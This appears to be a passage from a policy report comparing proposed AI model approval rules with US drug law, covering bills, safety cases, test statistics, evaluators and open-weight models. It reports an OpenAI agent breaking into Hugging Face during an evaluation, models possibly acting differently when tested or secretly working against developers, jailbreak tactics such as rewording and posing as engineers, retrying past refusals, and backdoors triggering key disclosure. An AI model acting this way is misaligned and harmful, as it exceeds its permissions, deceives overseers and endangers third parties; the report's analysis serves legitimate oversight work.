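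Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would let the government block certain AI models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the bill, which was based on unnamed aides and others involved in the talks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

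The three senators leading the talks were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. By mid-September they had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. If the government could block a model only after deciding it was unsafe, a model with inconclusive safety evidence would still be released. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts.

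### Harm before release

A rule about releases does not protect people from harm that occurs before release. Most of thalidomide's American victims were exposed to the drug while it was officially under investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models, including one it had not released, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal evaluation.

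Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after that disclosure. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to others. Both limits seem to exclude the breach that prompted the bill.

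The bill also covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no previous-year earnings, so the shutdown power would apparently not apply to Merrow when it first went on sale.

The FRONTIER Act covers training and internal use better. Its emergency orders can stop a developer from doing either, and verifiers have to assess the risks of internal use. A large developer would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of those risks, normally every three months. The department would still have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before stopping anything, so a developer could run an experiment without permission. Drug companies could do the same after 1962 once they had notified the FDA.

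### Does any proposal match 1962?

The table compares each rule with the two drug laws. "Release" in the fifth column means the model can be released if officials do nothing.

| Rule | Who produces the evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | Standard of proof | If officials do nothing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law | Sponsor, on safety | Sponsor before the deadline, government after it | Adequate tests show safety | Sale from day 60, or day 180 at the latest | Replaced in 1962 |
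| 1962 drug law | Sponsor, on safety and effectiveness | Sponsor | Adequate tests for safety, substantial evidence for effectiveness | No sale | In force, with later changes |
| US executive order | Developer, if it volunteers | Nobody has to prove anything | None | Release | In force, scheme unpublished |
| Export letter to Anthropic | Developer | Developer | Left to officials | No export | Reported in June |
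| White House accord | Developer, if it keeps its promise | Nobody has to prove anything | None | Release | Signed in September, not enforceable |
| EU AI Act | Developer, and the Commission if it tests the model | Commission | A serious and substantiated concern, to order a reduction in risk | Release | Commission's powers began on 2 August |
| State laws | Developer | State, which must prove a breach | None for safety itself | Release | California's in force, New York's from January, Illinois's passed |
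| FRONTIER Act | Developer and licensed verifiers | Commerce Department | Adequate evidence of imminent catastrophic risk | Release, and any order lapses | Bill, under revision |
| American AI Security Act | Developer and NSA | Partly the developer, until the deadline | Left to regulations | Release after 30 or 60 days | Bill, in committee |
| Senate draft | Disputed | Government, as reported | Undecided | Undecided | No text by mid-September |
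| Anthropic's draft | Developer and registered evaluators | Commerce Department, before a judge | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Release | Private draft |

None of the AI rules in the table requires every developer to prove its model is safe and wait for approval. The export letter is the only one under which a developer could not proceed without approval, and it covered only the export of one company's models. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer has to wait, but the waiting period ends automatically.

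S. 2938, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, uses the ban on release differently. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to supply detailed information about a model's training and design. A developer could not deploy its model until it met these requirements, and would owe at least $1 million for each day it broke the rule. Merrow's developer would have to hand over its study before release, but an inconclusive result alone would not keep Merrow off the market. The bill would close the gap that let Massengill sell its untested elixir, without putting the burden of persuasion on the developer.

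Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as barring the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. As under the 1962 amendments, government inaction would not permit a release. But for these systems the bill is closer to a prohibition than to an approval rule, whereas the drug law gave sponsors a way to win approval.

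The closest match to the 1962 law is still a proposal outside Congress, the approval rule in *Certified Safe*. But neither it nor the other AI rules include the law's best-known requirement, that a developer prove its product does what it claims. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to consider a model's benefits, but only to weigh them against catastrophic risk, so a harmless chatbot would pass even if it were useless.

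### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of the bills has become law, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants his shutdown bill passed before then. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, which should help him in the new Congress if the bill fails in this one.

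Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later. The reported changes would require more evidence from developers but would not make them wait for approval.

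President Trump can veto any of these bills. In the podcast episode *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin notes that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted to override, supporters would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and perhaps kill switches could win that much support, but that stronger rules would probably have to be weakened. The first three measures would mostly give the government more information or let it act after something had gone wrong.

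States may move faster, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override three existing state laws on frontier developers for three years. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no such time limit. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, expressly including any requirement to get approval before releasing a model. A state could not pass its own version of the 1962 law for AI, even though the federal bill does not require approval either. Trahan's outline would override only weaker state laws, so a state could still require approval before release.

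## Could an AI developer prove that a model is safe?

If Congress copied the 1962 law and made Merrow's developer prove the model safe before releasing it, the developer could run enough tests to show that Merrow rarely does harm in ordinary use. But it could not show in the same way that nobody will get Merrow to help with an attack, because attackers look for the cases in which a model fails. The main proposals therefore rely on other kinds of evidence, such as a list of agreed tests, a written argument or monitoring after release.

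### What would go in the application?

Verafen's application covers one compound, at a stated dose, for pain after surgery. The sponsor measures pain and liver damage in patients who resemble the people who will take the drug, so a trial of a few hundred patients can help predict what will happen to a million.

Merrow has no defined use equivalent to a drug's indication. People ask it to draft letters, write software and explain a rash, and they will find uses that its developer never considered. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but some of Verafen's safety evidence carries over because the drug passes through the liver in much the same way whether the patient has a surgical wound or a migraine. Tests of the letters Merrow drafts would give a regulator almost no evidence about whether it is safe in uses involving water plants.

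Merrow's composition also changes. Its weights stay the same until the developer replaces them, but the product includes instructions, filters and links to other software. Mondaq (2026), summarising an FDA paper on medical devices, lists the model, the prompts and the guardrails among the parts that can alter such a product's behaviour over time. Merrow may also give different answers to the same question.

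The developer cannot measure the harm that matters most, because nobody would let volunteers attack a real water plant. Instead, it uses a surrogate endpoint, the number of break-ins at a simulated plant. Real plants may have alert staff who would stop an amateur, or older software that would let one in. Validating the surrogate would require data on real attacks, which nobody wants to collect.

The approach used for drugs fits a narrower product much better. Suppose a company uses Merrow to build an adviser that tells people with chest pain whether to call an ambulance.

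| Part of the application | Verafen | Merrow | Chest-pain adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | Pain after surgery | Almost anything a user types | Deciding who needs an ambulance |
| Composition | One compound at a stated dose | Weights, instructions, filters and tools, all subject to change | One version of these, until the next update |
| Endpoint | Pain relief and liver injury | Break-ins at a simulated plant | Missed heart attacks and needless ambulances |
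| Population | Surgical patients | Everyone who might use it, including attackers | People with chest pain |

The company could test the adviser on the records of thousands of patients with known diagnoses. But good results would not show whether Merrow can help someone attack a water plant.

### Should the developer have to prove a benefit?

A drug only has to do what its label claims. Merrow's developer makes no single claim, so a regulator would have to pick some benefits to test or ask for proof for every use.

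The 1962 effectiveness rule was needed mainly because patients and doctors cannot easily tell whether a drug helped. That reason is weaker for much of what Merrow does. A programmer can run the code Merrow writes and see whether it works. If Merrow were useless, most users would notice after losing a subscription fee and some time. The rule makes more sense for the chest-pain adviser, because its users cannot check the answer and its maker has a specific claim to test.

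A model's benefits also affect how much risk is acceptable, as a drug's do. But a cancer patient who takes a toxic drug gets both the benefit and the risk, whereas Merrow's benefits go to its users and the risk of an attack falls on the people who drink the town's water. Peltzman valued drugs by what buyers would pay for them, but what users would pay for Merrow does not show whether the town should accept that risk.

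Ignoring benefits would also be a mistake. The skill that helps an amateur break into a plant could help the plant's engineers find and fix the same weakness. A rule based only on dangerous abilities would count that skill only against Merrow.

No trial could measure Merrow's total benefit, since it depends on what millions of people do with the model. The FRONTIER Act would accept anticipated benefits, which a developer can easily exaggerate. A regulator could reasonably demand proof of specific claims, like the adviser's, and consider the broader benefits only when tests find a serious danger to weigh them against.

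### How many clean tests would be enough?

Suppose Merrow does something seriously harmful in a share p of ordinary requests. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean tests, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

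p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, all n tests would pass less than one time in twenty. If even one test fails, the bound rises, and the developer needs more tests to rule out the same rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4,700 |
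| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 470,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | About 47 million |

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may still be too high. If people sent Merrow 100 million requests a day, it would fail 1,000 times a day.

A computer can run 300,000 tests cheaply, but someone has to judge whether each answer was harmful. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The developer could use another model as the judge, but if that model missed half of the failures, the true failure rate could be twice the calculated bound. Tests with human volunteers are even harder to scale up, since the water-plant study would need 300,000 people using Merrow.

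Drug sponsors do not meet this standard either. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. The FDA can approve the drug if its benefits justify that uncertainty, and it relies on later reports to find rarer harms. This is tolerable partly because each bad reaction injures one patient. One successful attack on a water plant could injure a whole town, so an AI regulator has more reason to worry about very rare failures and is less able to wait for reports of the first few.

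### Why attackers break the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. An attacker whom Merrow refuses can reword the request, pose as a plant engineer or split the task into innocent-looking steps. Even if each attempt were independent and had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, a program that made 300,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would do better by learning from each refusal, and could publish any wording that worked for others to use.

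Tests can also be less independent than they look. Suppose the developer writes 300 questions and has a computer reword each one a thousand times. If Merrow handles every version of a question the same way, the developer has run 300 independent tests rather than 300,000, and has ruled out only failure rates above 1 in 100.

Developers often hire experts to attack a model before its release. These tests are useful evidence, but they measure how hard the model was for the experts to break and don't show how often it will fail in public use. If 50 experts spend 40 hours each and find nothing, 2,000 hobbyists could match their 2,000 hours of testing in an hour after release.

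New uses cause a similar problem even when no one intends harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious mistake, about 1% of tasks with 1,000 actions will include one. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

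### The aircraft model

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for approving AI models, takes most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. It describes a new regulator that would oversee any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The developer would first apply for permission to train. It would describe the model's design and data, its security and safety measures, and what it expected the model to be able to do at several points during training. The regulator could pause training if the model's abilities far exceeded the forecast. This would give the regulator control at the experimental stage, the stage at which Merrell was able to send thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors.

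During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements, and the developer would plan experiments for each one, to be run once training was over. The regulator would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the experiments, ideally without saying in advance which ones. *Certified Safe* supports this with the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road.

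If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating how the developer could release it. Any other release would be illegal. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could offer more evidence, change the model or ask for a narrower release, such as offering Merrow only to vetted customers.

FAA requirements are specific. A twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway, and emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after a landing. The FAA adds conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Engineers know how these figures relate to accidents because they have studied flight for more than a century.

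A comparable requirement might be that Merrow must not raise amateurs' success rate at the simulated plant by more than one percentage point. Three successes in 300 with Merrow and one in 300 without it cannot rule out a rise of two points, so Merrow would fail and its developer would need a larger trial. But nobody knows whether a one-point limit would make real plants safe, or how many other dangers belong on the list. *Certified Safe* grades both writing a complete list and demonstrating each requirement as "deep" challenges, meaning that they need significant further work before approval could succeed. A regulator could follow the procedure today and still approve a dangerous model because the list left something out.

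### Safety cases

A developer could instead be required to argue that its model is safe overall. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

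Engineers in several industries draw these arguments as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Merrow's main claim might be that releasing it will not noticeably raise the risk of an attack on a water plant. Three claims could support it:

- Merrow gives amateurs little useful help, according to the volunteer trial.
- Filters stop most dangerous requests, according to the experts who tried to get past them.
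- Staff notice suspicious accounts and close them, according to practice drills.

If each of the three protections fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, an attacker gets past all three one time in 1,000. But if all three fail against the same trick, such as posing as a plant engineer, the attacker succeeds one time in ten. A good safety case states the independence assumption so that critics can test it. It can also cover attackers, whom the 3/n calculation leaves out. Its weakness is that the company that wants to release the model writes the argument, and a well-written argument may still be wrong.

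OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards higher scores. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called those "an aspirational north star". It said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

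According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the guidelines, a member of another team must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then consider the case, and each of them can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, whereas under the 1938 drug law a new drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't act in time.

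OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The team that trains a model therefore carries the burden of persuasion, but it has to persuade colleagues whose employer earns money from the release, whereas the FDA's reviewers do not work for the drug's sponsor.

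OpenAI has since suggested common rules for the industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new level of capability before going further. The proposal does not define the levels or what a developer would have to do to pass.

### The FDA's own AI problem

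The FDA has to answer some of these questions itself, because companies want to use generative AI, which produces text or images, in medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency has authorised about 1,450 devices that use some form of AI, but apparently none that use generative AI. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

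The paper outlines a way to rank devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A device that only reports a patient's risk of heart disease would rank low on independence. One that independently ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke would rank high on both.

Devices would then go through tests modelled on how doctors qualify. The chest-pain adviser would first take something like a medical exam of its knowledge, reasoning and safety. Its maker would then have to confirm that it works in practice, perhaps by running it silently alongside emergency doctors and comparing its advice with theirs, or by running a randomised trial for a riskier device. The maker would have to test the finished adviser rather than Merrow on its own.

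The comparison with doctors has limits. A person who passes a medical exam has usually learned much that the exam does not cover, but a model can pass it and still make a mistake that no doctor would make, so the second stage matters more for the model. The adviser could also misjudge chest pain everywhere it is used on the same day, whereas a doctor treats one patient at a time.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitored the device closely afterwards. The maker might regularly repeat the exam against set pass marks, and clinicians might review samples of real conversations. Accelerated approval of drugs makes a similar trade, but Makena stayed on sale for years after its second trial failed. Software is easier to withdraw than a drug, so the trade could work better here if failing the exam took the adviser off the market automatically.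 If the FDA instead had to prove first that the adviser was causing harm, the burden of persuasion would shift to the government once sales began.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make the trade. Its device guidance already allows later data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She also points out that the paper does not explain how makers should set the standards a device has to meet, which she thinks should come before any discussion of testing. The FDA is still asking how many patients a confirmation study would need.

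### Who runs the tests?

The FDA relies on sponsors' trials partly because repeating a trial with thousands of patients would be slow and expensive. A regulator could repeat many computer tests of Merrow in days. But it would need skilled staff and access to the model, and testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons would also require secret information.

The NSA, which the June executive order assigned to test models for hacking abilities, has that information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and do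 not depend on money from AI developers.

Private evaluators are closer to the developers. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims:

- Training did not reward this behaviour.
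- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements make it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad result, because Apollo can report that it was unable to check something, but they don't let Apollo stop a release.

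The FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could run parts of the assessment of generative AI-enabled medical devices and maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If these organisations kept the questions secret, a developer could not train its model on the answers.

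### The model, the product or the company?

*Certified Safe* proposes regulating the model itself, so that a regulator could find a dangerous ability once, before thousands of companies built products on it. Deciding which models to cover is difficult. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The count is also open to dispute, because a developer might leave out a failed training run or the computing used to generate training data.

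Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research. Rules for companies can cover risks that a test of one model would miss, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a rival stealing research secrets. However, a regulator cannot approve a company the way it approves a drug. It can check that the company tests its models carefully, much as the FDA inspects drug factories, but a careful company may still release a dangerous model. A small company with a dangerous model might not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out requirements for individual models, but they would place them within the rules for companies.

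Regulating products gives the clearest evidence, as the chest-pain adviser shows, but the adviser's maker may know little about Merrow. The FDA's paper discusses letting a model's developer file information about it with the agency. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The sponsor would therefore bear the burden of persuasion for a system that another company had largely built.

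A law can combine these choices, as the 1962 amendments combined drug approval with factory inspections. An AI law could require the adviser's maker to prove its medical claims, require Merrow's developer to test for dangerous abilities, and let officials inspect how the developer runs those tests.

### When does a changed model need new proof?

Merrow's developer might update the model every few weeks. If every update needed a new trial with hundreds of volunteers, the developer might leave known faults unfixed to avoid the cost. But if updates needed no new evidence, the developer could win approval for a cautious version and then replace it.

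*Certified Safe* proposes a middle course. If the developer retrains a model during the approval process, it would have to repeat a large representative sample of the tests. After approval, it would have to tell the regulator about changes to the model's safety training and repeat some tests if the changes are significant, but it could keep the model available in the meantime.

The FDA's device rules require new checks when a maker changes a design. Lenz notes that a generative device may change continuously, or perform worse over time without any distinct modification. She suggests that makers could set out in advance which changes they plan to make and how they will check them. This would not help much if someone else made the change. For example, an update to Merrow could alter the chest-pain adviser overnight. The FDA has asked for comments on who should be responsible when a device's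 maker does not control the underlying model.

Repeated testing also gives an unsafe model more chances to pass. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 tests without a failure. If the developer made 20 small changes that left the failure rate the same, and repeated all the tests after each one, the chance of passing at least once would be about 64%. The regulator would need to see every attempt, just as the FDA needs to see the trials that found no effect.

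Sometimes the model stays the same but people learn to do more with it. Programmers build new tools around it or find better ways to instruct it, and an amateur who failed at the simulated plant in March might succeed in September with the same weights. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that the regulator and the developer periodically retest approved models, using the best techniques available at the time.

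## What would the rule mean for open-weight models?

When a drug turns out to be dangerous, the FDA can withdraw its approval and have the stock seized. In 1937 inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons of elixir sulfanilamide. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and change. A wrong approval is therefore harder to correct than it is for a drug, which strengthens the case for demanding proof before release. But drug law offers little help with the fact that other people will alter the model after release, or that a rival in another country may publish a similar one within months.

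### No recall

If Merrow runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. Before publishing the weights, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that AISI tested, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

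In the imaginary safety case for Merrow, an attacker would get past three independent protections one time in 1,000. Publishing the weights would remove two of them, the filters and the staff who close suspicious accounts, so the attacker would succeed one time in ten.

Emergency powers would also be much weaker. The European Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but the developer of an open-weight model could only stop distributing its own copy. A regulator could not accept weaker evidence before release in return for close monitoring afterwards, because the developer cannot see how people use the weights and could not recall them if it learned of harm.

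A refusal to release a model's weights is much easier to reverse than a release. A developer that keeps Merrow's weights private in March can publish them in September, after running a larger trial, although nobody can use them during those six months.

### What openness offers in return

Those six months may be valuable. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists gains in innovation, competition and transparency, and a wider spread of decision-making power. AISI adds that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and pay only for the computing. The provider also cannot change the model they are using, so the maker of the chest-pain adviser could keep using the version it had tested.

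Outsiders can also look for faults in published weights, and some of AISI's own safety research depends on this access. The maker of ordinary software can usually repair a fault for everyone. Merrow's developer could publish a corrected version, but an attacker would keep the old one. Inspection after release therefore protects honest users better than it protects the townspeople whose water supply an attacker is targeting.

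Supporters of openness also say that defenders need capable models they can run themselves. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

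Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of results from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a finding that supports Papadatos. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received them. Users were exposed during that time even though the defenders had already found and repaired the faults.

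### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued that an open model should answer only for its marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises their method in six steps. Applied to Merrow, they would run as follows:

1. Name the threat, such as amateurs attacking a water plant.
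2. Work out how often amateurs would succeed without open models.
3. Describe the plant's existing defences.
4. Measure what publishing Merrow would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) came to a similar view that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even for someone who could perfectly predict how future models would perform. NTIA advised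 the government to monitor open models but not restrict them, though it did not rule out restricting later models if the government gathered evidence to justify it.

Both works concerned the models of early 2024, so their findings on the evidence are now out of date. The framework is still useful, but it doesn't settle which side loses if nobody can measure the marginal risk. NTIA put both burdens on the government, which had to collect the evidence and could not restrict anything until the evidence was strong enough. Under the 1962 rule, the same lack of evidence would have prevented developers from releasing the weights.

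The framework also leaves the choice of baseline open to argument. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers allowed a comparison with either closed models or older technology. Suppose a large trial finds that amateurs break into the simulated plant 1% of the time with a search engine, 3% with a rival's hosted model and 3% with Merrow. Merrow triples the risk compared with the search engine but seems to add none compared with the rival's model. But if the testers had switched off the rival's filters, the trial would hide the difference that publishing Merrow's weights makes, because a real attacker would have to get past the rival's filters but could simply remove Merrow's.

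A regulator could instead compare Merrow with the best open model already published. If it refuses any model that doubles the amateurs' success rate, and each new open model raises that rate by a fifth, every model passes. After eight releases the rate is 4.3 times the original (1.2⁸), an increase the regulator would have refused in one step. If the regulator measured from a fixed starting point, the fourth model would fail, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. But refusing the fourth model would achieve little if the third were already on thousands of computers.

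### One trial, two answers

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, which makes the trial a somewhat better guide to open-weight models than a test with the classifiers on.

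The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

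Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that it helped at all. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Suppose Merrow's developer had submitted these pooled results. If the regulator had to prove that the model helps novices, it would fail, because the interval includes 1, the value for no effect. If the developer had to prove that the model does not double novices' success, it would also fail, because the interval includes 2.

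The standard of proof can reverse both outcomes. Treating the estimate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a roughly 13% chance of a doubling.

| Who must prove what | Standard of proof | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, that the model helps novices | The whole 95% interval is above 1 | Release |
| Regulator, that the model helps novices | More likely than not | No release |
| Developer, that success does not double | The whole 95% interval is below 2 | No release |
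| Developer, that success does not double | More likely than not | Release |

The second row depends entirely on the unplanned analysis. On the planned endpoint, people with AI did slightly worse, so the regulator would lose under either standard.

A larger trial could settle the matter, but it would have to be much larger. The number of people needed in each group is about:

n = (2.8 ÷ ln(2/r))² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂]

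Here r is the true ratio of the success rates, p₁ is the rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The constant 2.8 gives an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls below 2. With p₁ at 6.6%, the developer would need about 460 people in each group if AI made no difference, and about 1,500 if AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4.

The choice of endpoint matters as much as the size. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus. A written plan is a surrogate for doing the work, and Hong and colleagues think tests of knowledge may overstate what novices can do in the lab. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

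But the trial may also understate the danger from open weights. An attacker could retrain a published model on specialist data, which no participant could do, and stronger models have appeared since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

In the United States, the Constitution might limit Congress's power to choose who carries the burden of proof. Courts usually require the government to justify stopping speech in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. If courts did treat publishing weights as speech, a rule that kept Merrow private because the evidence about it was inconclusive would be hard to defend.

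### Who is the sponsor of a modified model?

A company that reformulates another firm's drug generally has to file its own application. Under the same rule, anyone who retrained Merrow's weights for a new purpose (fine-tuning) would have to file a new application. Most could not afford a trial, and criminals would fine-tune the model without applying.

The rule could instead make the original developer responsible for every version, but the developer would then have to vouch for models it had never seen. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes that paper and two tampering experiments. In one, the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor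 to hide a backdoor in an Alibaba model. A secret trigger made the altered model disclose a project's passwords and keys. In the other, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

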